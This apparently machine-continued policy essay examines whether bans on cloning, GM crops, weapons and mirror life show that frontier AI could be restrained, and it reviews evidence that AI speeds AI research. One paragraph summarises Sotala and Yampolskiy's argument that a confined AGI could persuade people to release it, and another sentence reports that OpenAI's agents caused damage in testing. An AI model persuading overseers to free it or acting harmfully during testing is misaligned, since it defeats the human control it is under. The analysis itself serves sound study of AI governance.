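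GM crops cover a wide area, but only a few kinds are widely grown. Soybeans and maize make up 84% of the total area, and cotton and oilseed rape nearly all the rest, according to the Japanese agriculture ministry's *ＧＭ農作物の栽培面積の推移*. Much of this harvest becomes animal feed, oil, syrup or cloth. Mohorčich found that companies were much more likely to abandon GM foods that people would eat directly, even in the United States, where restaurant chains worried that campaigners would attack their French fries. Consumers' distaste therefore shaped which GM crops exist, even in countries that never restricted them.

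Poor countries that sold food to Europe also held back, for fear of losing their customers. More than 130 countries negotiated the Biosafety Protocol, a 2000 treaty that lets a government demand information and give or refuse consent before GM seeds enter the country. Safrin calls it the first treaty to regulate the peaceful use of an emerging technology. But it mainly governs trade and release into the environment, and it exempts organisms bound for a sealed laboratory from the consent procedure. Even the most ambitious international rule on GM crops therefore left research largely alone.

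Safrin suggests that so many governments were willing to refuse GM crops partly because a few countries dominated them, whereas inventors and manufacturers in many countries had a share in the mobile phone from the beginning. A government loses little by rejecting a product that mainly enriches foreign companies. But the early pattern of refusal did not last. By 2024, 26 developing countries had 57% of the world's GM plantings, according to ISAAA's *Developing Nations Drive Global GM Crop Growth* (2026).

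### What it did to European research

The moratorium applied to product approvals, but it also greatly reduced research. Researchers in the EU have to notify the authorities before testing a GM plant outdoors. These notifications peaked at 264 in 1997, according to the European Commission (2008), then fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) attributes the fall mainly to the moratorium. American regulators were meanwhile approving roughly a thousand trials a year, so a lack of research ideas alone does not explain the fall.

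A survey for the European Commission found that 61% of private companies and 39% of universities and research institutes had cancelled GM projects, the NZ Herald reported. About 22% of respondents gave legal uncertainty as their main reason, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*. The answers may overstate the effect of the law, because companies that wanted the moratorium lifted had a reason to blame it. But the official count of trials, which does not depend on respondents' opinions, also fell steeply.

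Research did not recover when the moratorium ended. Scientists filed over 100 applications for field trials in 2009 but only 41 in the first months of 2012, according to All About Feed's *European GM crop area diminishes* (2012). In January 2012 BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina and stop developing GM crops intended only for Europe. Klaus Menrad, who wrote the survey report, had warned of such departures almost a decade earlier. These departures support Hughes's objection that a ban sends research abroad.

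Some European research survived. Spain's national biosafety commission met in November and December 2025 to review a field trial of maize that the seed company Pioneer had edited with CRISPR to resist two fungal diseases, according to its *Evaluación de riesgo de una liberación en campo de plantas de maíz*. Charpentier did much of her research on CRISPR in Sweden. That work began as a study of how bacteria defend themselves against viruses, so restrictions on GM crops would not have affected it. General progress in biology opened an easier route to a capability that European governments had discouraged, which is roughly what Bostrom's technological completion conjecture predicts.

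### Heritable genome editing and the breach of 2018

CRISPR also works on human embryos. Changes made to an early embryo can pass to the person's children, so most countries treat them differently from gene therapy for a patient. Chinese scientists reported the first attempt in 2015, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. They injected 86, tested 54 of the survivors and found that CRISPR had cut the intended gene in 28, but only a few contained the replacement DNA. The organisers of an international summit that December concluded it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it.

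In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos that were then carried to term. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and edited a gene called CCR5 in their embryos to try to make the children resistant to the virus. Twin girls were born that autumn and a third child the following year. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and the twins may carry different edits in different cells.

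Sandberg cites He Jiankui as someone who acted without state oversight, and treats the case as support for the completion conjecture. But he did not work alone. He had a university post and a staff, he needed fertility doctors, and several scientists abroad knew of his plans or of the pregnancy. Joy had counted on scientists to report violations, but here some objected privately and nobody raised a public alarm in time.

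Chinese rules from 2003 already forbade what He Jiankui did, but they carried no criminal penalty of their own. A court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally and in December 2019 sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. China then amended its criminal law, and since March 2021 the maximum sentence for implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has been seven years in prison, for the most serious cases. In a review of national policies published in 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it.

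The United States relies on a weaker barrier. Since late 2015, a clause in Congress's annual budget has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it, and it does not stop private laboratories from editing embryos without implanting them.

Investors have noticed the gap. In 2025 Manhattan Genomics, co-founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, said it wanted to correct disease-causing mutations in embryos. Another American company, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI to research the same idea. It promised to establish whether editing was safe before attempting a pregnancy. Earlier that year, three scientific and industry organisations for cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year international moratorium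 on heritable editing. A company that can lawfully improve the method during such a moratorium could be ready to sell it as soon as the moratorium ended.

The ban survived He Jiankui's breach. However badly he treated the three children whose genes he edited, they can pass the edits only to their own descendants. Governments had time to discover the breach, punish him and tighten the law, but they might not get that chance with a machine that copies itself.

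### How far use and development can come apart

The three cases give the sceptics a good deal of support. Between 1997 and 2024, the bans on cloning babies remained in place while scientists went from cloning one sheep to producing healthy cloned monkeys. Europe kept GM crops out of its fields while the rest of the world planted over 200 million hectares of them. In each case, the forbidden act became easier while people refrained from it. Anyone trying to clone a person today would start with far better methods than Antinori had in 2001.

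But whether development went on depends on what counts as the technology. Development of nuclear transfer flourished, but nobody has a working prototype of human reproductive cloning, partly because of the bans. Learning to clone people safely would require many experimental pregnancies, each of which the law forbids. Heritable editing faces the same obstacle. A laboratory can study edited embryos for a few days, but nobody can learn whether an edited person stays healthy without creating one.

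When a technology's final tests have to take place on people or outdoors, banning its use also bans the last stage of its development. GM crops are a milder example. A plant can do well in a greenhouse and fail in a field, so researchers who could not easily run field trials could invent new plants but had trouble finding out which ones worked.

Stopping wide use can also stop development, by making it unprofitable. Suppose a new crop costs $100 million to develop and would bring in $80 million in the Americas and $50 million in Europe. If both markets are open, a company expects to make $30 million and develops the crop. If Europe refuses the crop, the company expects to lose $20 million, so it doesn't develop the crop for anyone. If sales in the Americas alone were worth $150 million, the company would develop the crop even if Europe refused it. Maize and soybeans are like the second case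 because their markets outside Europe are enormous. Crops for poor farmers are more like the first, and an article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that opposition did the most harm to publicly funded programmes to develop such crops.

Researchers tend to go where there is funding. Mohorčich found that laboratories kept developing new GM products, but more slowly and with less funding than they would have had in a larger market. In human cloning, scientists also gained a better alternative. In 2006 and 2007 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto turned mouse and then human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without using eggs or cloned embryos. Many researchers adopted this method, and much of the medical case for perfecting human nuclear transfer disappeared.

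The sceptics are right that neither cloning nor GM food research stopped as a whole field, but wrong to assume that restraint on use doesn't affect development. Restraint slowed development most where the excluded market was a large share of the total, where tests required the forbidden act, and where researchers had an alternative. It did little to slow methods that had other uses, such as nuclear transfer, which was also funded by cattle and pet cloning, and CRISPR, which had uses in nearly all of biology.

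### When the danger comes before deployment

For cloning and GM foods, a ban on use is usually enough, because most of the harm that people fear comes from use. A cloned embryo that nobody implants cannot suffer as a sick child would, though people who object to creating embryos for research consider that harmful too. GM seed in a locked store cannot cross with wild plants. Governments could let research continue for decades and still prevent the outcome they were worried about.

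The same policy would fail for a technology that can cause a disaster while its makers are still testing it. A nanomachine that could copy itself outdoors would be dangerous as soon as the first one worked, and a law against selling it would not help if it escaped from the laboratory. Advanced AI raises the same problem. OpenAI's agents did their damage in July 2026 during testing, which a ban on use would have allowed.

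Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a basic difficulty with confining an AGI. A perfectly sealed system would be useless because nobody could observe it, but any channel through which people learn from the system also lets it influence them. The system might persuade someone to release it. Its owners would also be tempted to give it more freedom, because a system that can act for itself is more useful. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that confinement might help for a while with less advanced systems but would fail against a true superintelligence.

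Lost sales would also discourage AI research less than they discouraged GM research. A seed company earns nothing from a crop that farmers aren't allowed to plant, but an AI company could use a system it can't legally sell to write software, trade shares or design the next system. A government might want an unreleased system for its own intelligence agencies. A law that forbade only public release would still allow a company to build the superintelligence that the law's supporters feared.

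## What other held-back technologies show

People have held back many technologies besides cloning and GM foods, including some that governments once badly wanted. Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has collected dozens of possible cases. Maas thinks these cases should make people slightly more optimistic about restraint in general, but does not conclude that restraining AI would be easy or wise.

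### Maas's survey of restraint

By Maas's count, states have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Ten countries have built the weapons, so about 70% of the programmes ended without a bomb. The ten include South Africa, which dismantled its six bombs around 1990. Some countries had little choice but to stop. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes. Sandberg thinks efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have depended more on political pressure than on law.

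Maas also lists weapons that every interested country abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would scatter radioactive "death dust" without a nuclear explosion, even though no treaty banned such weapons. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

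Maas argues that lists of held-back technologies are too short because unbuilt technologies leave few records. People remember the weapons that armies used, but rejected proposals are barely recorded, if at all. And when a government drops a promising project because of its dangers, people later wrongly assume that it could never have worked.

Maas is probably right about the undercount. But many of the missing cases must be ideas people dropped because they were expensive or useless, and those are poor evidence that people can refuse something they want. Teller's 10-gigaton bomb may be one of them. The area a nuclear explosion flattens grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield, so a thousand 10-megaton bombs would flatten about ten times as much as one 10-gigaton bomb. Maas found that fear of the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have driven the decision to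 hold back in only a few cases.

Weather weapons are also weaker evidence than they look. From 1967 to 1972 the US military seeded clouds over supply routes in Southeast Asia to make the rainy season last longer. The programme stopped five years before countries signed a convention against hostile weather modification in 1977, although Maas credits treaties with ending such programmes. Cloud seeding was unreliable, and according to Sandberg nobody has made weather modification militarily useful since.

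A decision to drop a weapon can also be temporary. In 1964 the United States abandoned a cruise missile with a nuclear-powered engine, which would have spread radioactive exhaust along its path. Russia later developed one and announced in October 2025 that it had flown 14,000 kilometres. The world had gone about sixty years without the weapon, which is typical, since AI Impacts found that most of the historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years. These pauses suggest that a long moratorium is possible, but they are little evidence that relinquishment could be permanent.

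### Geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials

A better test is a technology that offered somebody a large gain. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect it. A government has not resisted a temptation if it rejects a useless bomb, or if it rejects a useful one only because the bomb might explode in its own arsenal.

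AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a set of case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, covers three cases, of which geoengineering involves the most money. Aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. The case studies put the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Side effects such as lower solar power output might cost up to another $100 billion a year.

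No country has tried geoengineering. Climate scientists long had an informal taboo on the subject and published only one or two papers a year. Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo with a paper in 2006, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. When Heninger wrote, scientists had proposed two outdoor experiments since 2010, but neither had gone ahead, largely because environmental groups campaigned against them and most climate scientists were opposed. Korzekwa (2023) points out in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that opponents object that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but the evidence is missing because they have blocked the research.

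This restraint has since weakened. In May 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. That autumn a start-up called Stardust said it had raised $60 million to develop the technology.

Only some countries have refused nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, after Fukushima, when 94% of voters rejected it. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. The United States kept its reactors but almost stopped building new ones, because those begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. AI Impacts blames the increases on safety rules that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening, sometimes while a plant was under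 construction.

Heninger estimates what the United States lost because of this. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a year. If a fifth of it, 800 million MWh, came from nuclear power instead of coal, and nuclear power cost $20 less per MWh under better rules, the country would save $16 billion a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per million MWh, mostly through air pollution, so the switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year.

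The $20 is the most doubtful number. Heninger starts from a cost of $150 per MWh for new American nuclear power, of which construction makes up 80%. South Korea builds reactors for a quarter of the American price. Matching that would reduce the total to 150 × (0.2 + 0.8/4) = $60 per MWh, less than most estimates for coal. But lighter rules might not be enough to match South Korea. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2020 that safety rules explained only part of the rise in American construction costs, and that falling productivity on building sites also contributed. Assuming that nuclear power would replace coal also raises the estimated benefit. If it replaced natural gas instead, the financial saving would almost disappear and the number of deaths prevented would fall to about 2,000 a year.

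People also disagree about whether the rules are too strict. Korzekwa thinks public support for them is badly mistaken. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) defends two principles behind the rules against critics: that even a tiny dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, and that operators should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. If Guerra and Khlaaf are right, part of the $16 billion bought safety.

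Refusing to build reactors slowed the development of better ones. Reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when costs began to rise. AI Impacts reports that countries still build reactors designed before then. Even an experimental molten salt reactor in China is based on one that ran at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1965 to 1969.

Demand for electricity is now encouraging a return to nuclear power. According to AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, the US government is fast-tracking nuclear projects because AI companies need more electricity than the grid can supply. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025.

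Human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose, are the third case. They can test a vaccine in two months, whereas waiting for volunteers to catch the disease usually takes many months or years. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in one, but researchers did not run any until regulators had approved several vaccines.

AI Impacts attributes the delay mainly to the boards that review the ethics of medical research. Congress created the American boards in 1974 after a series of scandals, including one at a New York school where researchers gave hepatitis to mentally disabled children. A board can expect public anger if it approves a harmful study but little credit if it approves one that saves lives, so it has good reason to be cautious.

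Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have brought the vaccines forward by two months. Over 25 months, the pandemic killed an estimated 1.1–1.4 million people in the United States and cost the country an estimated $10–22 trillion. That averages about 100,000 deaths and $0.8–1.8 trillion every two months. But when Heninger compares American deaths in the years before and after vaccines became available, having them two months earlier would have saved only 20,000 lives. Heninger considers both figures underestimates, though either could also be too high, since earlier results would have saved nobody until factories could make the doses.

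Challenge trials are also the weakest example of refusal. AI Impacts has described them as regulated almost out of existence, but according to Heninger's own case study, review boards have approved them for dozens of diseases. Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* calls them standard practice for malaria and dengue vaccines, and says they were indispensable in developing a malaria vaccine that the World Health Organization has endorsed.

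Korzekwa's main doubt about all three cases is whether anyone in a position to act could have captured the value.

| Technology | Estimated gain to society | Gain to those who could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
| Nuclear power in the United States | $16 billion a year and up to 20,000 lives a year | Some share of the $16 billion for power companies |
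| COVID-19 challenge trials | Trillions of dollars and at least hundreds of thousands of lives worldwide | Probably billions of dollars for Pfizer or Moderna |

The sums people gave up, shown in the last column, are still large. But a government that would gain $10 billion a year from geoengineering, and would face worldwide protests for it, is much less tempted than it would be if it stood to gain trillions. Korzekwa expects AI companies to capture more of the value they create than builders of nuclear plants could, because AI companies can sell what they make. The three cases therefore show that social disapproval can outweigh billions of dollars, but not that it can outweigh trillions.

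### The Biological Weapons Convention

Arms control is a harder test, because a state that gives up a weapon may face an enemy that has kept it. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. Some of his advisers thought the weapons were too unpredictable to be very useful. They also feared that poorer countries would learn from American research a cheap way to kill as many people as a nuclear bomb could.

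The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. An agreement of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war. The parties to the new convention also promised never to develop, produce or stockpile them. But they could keep germs for vaccines and other peaceful purposes, and the equipment that grows bacteria for those purposes can also grow them for weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could instead complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

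In the early 1970s the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drugs business, to hide its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and bred antibiotic-resistant strains. Former insiders have said that many Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too. If so, the absence of inspections not only allowed the Soviet Union to hide its programme but also left the United States with no way to prove that it had ended its own.

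Even an accident did not expose the programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The best evidence came from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes and fled to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Two years later a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson published a map showing that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

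The convention therefore failed to stop development in the country where that mattered most, and other countries took well over a decade to confirm it. It may have done better elsewhere. No country now openly has a biological weapons programme, and Sandberg thinks that the taboo and general political agreement have limited the weapons' spread. Negotiators spent six years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

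### The ban on blinding lasers

The protocol on blinding lasers had no inspectors either, but it has held. In 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes two or three kilometres away, and the US Army was preparing to buy one that soldiers could mount on a rifle. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against such weapons, and the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser that autumn. Governments adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995, and it came into force on 30 July 1998. According to the Red Cross, this was the first time states had banned a weapon in advance since they outlawed exploding bullets in 1868.

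The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans much less than the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments may not use lasers designed to blind people permanently or supply them to anyone else, but they may still develop and make them. The protocol also does not cover an army that accidentally blinds someone while using a laser for another purpose, such as aiming a missile.

Armies gave up little by complying with the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, because they had other ways to stop an enemy soldier, including dazzling lasers. Cheating would also have been hard to hide, since hospitals would have filled with blinded soldiers, whereas a secret germ factory can pass for a vaccine plant. The protocol is therefore good evidence that states can refuse to use a weapon before anyone has suffered from it, but poor evidence that they can stop development. They did not try to, and laser technology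 has improved enormously since 1995.

### Mirror life

In December 2024 scientists called for restraint over mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. Its proteins, for instance, consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed.

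An immune system recognises germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so it might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that even a small initial population could spread through natural ecosystems, cause fatal infections and do irreversible damage.

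Some scientists had been trying to make mirror cells. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave two universities nearly $4 million to design, build and "safely deploy" them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* counts 38 scientists behind the warning. Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. The group asked for a moratorium and a public discussion of whether and how related research should continue. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that other researchers thought it too early to raise the alarm, because nobody had shown that a mirror organism was feasible.

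The restraint seems to have held so far. The scientists behind the warning do not believe that anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and several American funders have said they will not pay for it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. But *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reports that prevention is proving harder than one might expect, because scientists have to decide which research to allow. Mirror molecules could make good drugs, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. Making them does not require a living mirror cell, but each advance in making them brings such a cell closer. In 2022 a Chinese laboratory made mirror versions of the RNA in a ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. A workshop at the US National Academies discussed how to govern the steps between such molecules and a mirror bacterium that can reproduce.

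Kalra and colleagues want the United States to promise never to create mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying to. This is the opposite of More's advice to stay ahead of irresponsible builders. The promise makes sense here because a second mirror bacterium would not protect anyone from the first. They also advise working openly with China, since secrecy would make each country suspect the other of seeking a weapon.

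Mirror life is the closest of these cases to relinquishment in the strict sense, although the scientists asked only for a moratorium. It is also the least tested case. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, expects that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years, so nobody could successfully break the moratorium now, and nobody would lose much money by keeping it. The episode shows that scientists can give up their own ambition before a disaster forces them to, but they have not yet had to do so when they were close to achieving it.

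### When bans work and when they fail

The table below scores each case on Sandberg's three conditions for a ban that works: visible infrastructure or an obvious use, low demand, and a single point of decision. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved. The scores are rough because each condition is a matter of degree.

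| Technology | Visible equipment or obvious use | Low demand | Single point of decision | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Yes | No | Yes, one federal regulator | Most new building, which also slowed development |
| Geoengineering | Yes for use, less so for small experiments | Partly | No | Use, and for years outdoor experiments |
| Human challenge trials | Partly | No | Partly, since a review board decides on each study | Some trials, though the method survived |
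| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | No | Their spread to most countries, but not development by those that had them |
| Biological weapons | No | Partly | No | Open programmes, but not secret Soviet development |
| Blinding lasers | Yes for use | Yes | No | Use only |
| Weather weapons | Partly | Yes | No | Use, while military development lapsed |
| Mirror life | No | Yes | Partly, through a few funders | Development, so far |
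| Frontier AI | Yes | No | No | Nothing lasting so far |

Low demand seems to be the main reason these technologies were held back. No single authority controls blinding lasers, weather weapons or mirror life, and low demand also seems to explain why the ban on human cloning succeeded. Where demand was high, as with American nuclear power, restraining development required visible equipment and a strong regulator. None of these cases involved the whole world stopping development of something that many independent actors strongly wanted.

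The conditions fit these cases partly because Sandberg drew them from some of the same history. Demand is also hard to judge separately from the outcome. In 1995 blinding lasers seemed to have a willing buyer in the US Army and a willing seller in China, and demand looks low today partly because the ban removed the market. Korzekwa describes a similar effect in nuclear power, where the lack of new plants kept costs high, which then put off buyers. A government might therefore be able to lower demand by acting early, which is easier for mirror life than for a technology that already has customers.

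Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, does well only on visibility, because its data centres are enormous. But Korzekwa notes that outsiders may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. Demand is very high. Annual funding for AI was about $100 billion when Korzekwa wrote in 2023, and it has grown several times over since. There is also no single decision-maker, since competing companies in at least two rival countries lead the field.

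Maas identifies other features that helped countries give up technologies on their own. Some projects needed years of work with no profitable product along the way, so officials could cancel them without upsetting customers. In others, a single institution controlled the whole effort, or the public strongly disliked the idea. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next, and no single institution controls them. Public worry about AI is growing, but it has not yet made AI research as disreputable as geoengineering once was.

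In the table, nuclear weapons have the same scores as AI. Most countries have never acquired them, and AI Impacts thinks that bans on testing probably helped to limit their power, since the largest nuclear explosion took place in 1961. That is a considerable success, but the same degree of restraint might not be enough for AI. Korzekwa points out that the danger from most technologies grows with how much of them people build, so two nuclear power stations are about twice as risky as one. A single powerful AI system, however, might endanger the whole world.

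## Why technologies that speed up other technologies are harder to give up

A country that gives up a catalytic technology also loses some of the inventions the technology would have helped it make, and that loss may grow every year. An army that gives up blinding lasers, by contrast, loses little else. Critics of relinquishment therefore expect restraint to fail for AI and molecular nanotechnology, even though it has worked for human cloning and weather weapons. Their argument assumes that both technologies speed up invention. Researchers have begun to measure this effect for AI, but nobody can measure it for molecular nanotechnology because it doesn't exist yet.

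### How the advantage compounds

Suppose two countries have equal economies that grow at the same rate. One adopts a technology that raises its output once, by 5%, and the other refuses it. Twenty years later, the country that refused is still about 5% behind. If the technology instead raises the adopter's growth rate, so that its economy grows 3% relative to the other's each year, the adopter is about 81% ahead after 20 years (1.03^20 ≈ 1.81).

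| Effect of the technology | Adopter's lead after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gain of 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Growth advantage of 3% a year | 34% | 81% |
| The same, but half the advantage leaks to the abstainer | 16% | 35% |
| Advantage that starts at 3% and rises by one percentage point every five years | 41% | 141% |

The figure of 81% assumes that the technology works from the first day, that its effect stays constant and that none of the benefit reaches the country that refused. Some of it probably would, since countries that do almost no pharmaceutical research still buy new medicines. If the technology also improved itself, the figure would be higher, because the yearly advantage would grow. Even a steady extra 3% a year would more than double the long-run growth of American income per head, which has been about 2% a year.

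### What else an abstainer gives up

A country that abstains could fall behind in weapons as well as in wealth, and weapons are what a rival is least likely to share. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, wrote that steamships, repeating firearms and high explosives gave Western powers almost unchallenged supremacy in the nineteenth century. He thought nanotechnology could play a similar role in the twenty-first. Nuclear weapons make the comparison less exact, because they can let a country deter an invasion by a much richer rival. But deterrence might fail if the rival invented a way to find submarines or shoot down missiles.

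Catalytic technologies are also hard to define in a law, because many harmless-looking projects contribute to them. Reynolds, a law professor, saw problems with both narrow and broad bans on nanotechnology. A ban on assemblers alone would let researchers do most of the preparatory work, and somebody could finish the rest in secret. A ban broad enough to stop the preparation would also cover chip-making and much of biotechnology, which was Kurzweil's objection. Inspectors would also have little to look for, because the main tools were computers and scanning microscopes, which were inexpensive and which laboratories often built for themselves.

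Unfinished versions of a technology can bring in money to develop it further. An AI company sells its current model, spends the income on developing the next one, and uses the current model for some of that work. The builders of an atomic bomb had nothing to sell until the bomb was finished, so they needed a government to pay for everything. This works only if the unfinished versions are useful, which is true of AI but turned out not to be true of molecular nanotechnology.

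Finally, a country that gives up a catalytic technology also gives up the inventions it would have made possible. Hughes expected nanotechnology, genetic engineering and AI to cure diseases, provide new sources of energy and make people less vulnerable to epidemics and natural catastrophes. He thought renouncing them might be more dangerous over several decades than developing them. Nobody can say how large this loss would be, because it depends on discoveries that haven't been made. It may also influence politics less than its size would suggest, because patients can't campaign for a drug that nobody has thought of.

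### Whether AI speeds up AI research

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster (*Progress Report*, 2025). Models have improved a lot since then, so the result is a poor guide to late 2026. But it is a good reason to distrust surveys in which AI companies' employees estimate how much AI helps them.

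Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, directly tested the ability to choose good experiments instead of relying on self-reports. They wrote eight open-ended research problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as selecting training data. The person or model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results. In every run, the same separate AI system wrote the code and ran it on a single AI chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each problem, and used the best attempt as the standard.

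The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, was only 0.03 times as efficient as the standard. The efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123.

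But *TasteVal* also found that the quality of the models' final answers, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the test may leave little room for invention.

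The problems also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. *TasteVal* also does not test whether a model can choose problems worth solving. It is strong evidence that AI can speed up one part of AI research, but it can't show how much AI speeds up the whole process.

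METR tried to measure the whole process of AI development at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of the causes are additive, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

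The estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica reports that the result varies between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

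Another possible explanation for the faster pace is a change in how models are trained. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of forum comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to help much with research. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, perhaps because the same change in training reached Anthropic later. The research group Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others, which offers some support for this explanation.

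METR accepts that other causes probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025, so the two accounts differ mainly about 2026. METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, which is a reason to give its estimate more weight, although readers largely cannot check that data themselves.

OpenAI has published a different kind of record, which covers pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In their fitted trend, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

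This shows that pretraining improved suddenly, but not that AI was the cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then put two years of ordinary human research into one new model in about March 2026. The long flat stretch fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

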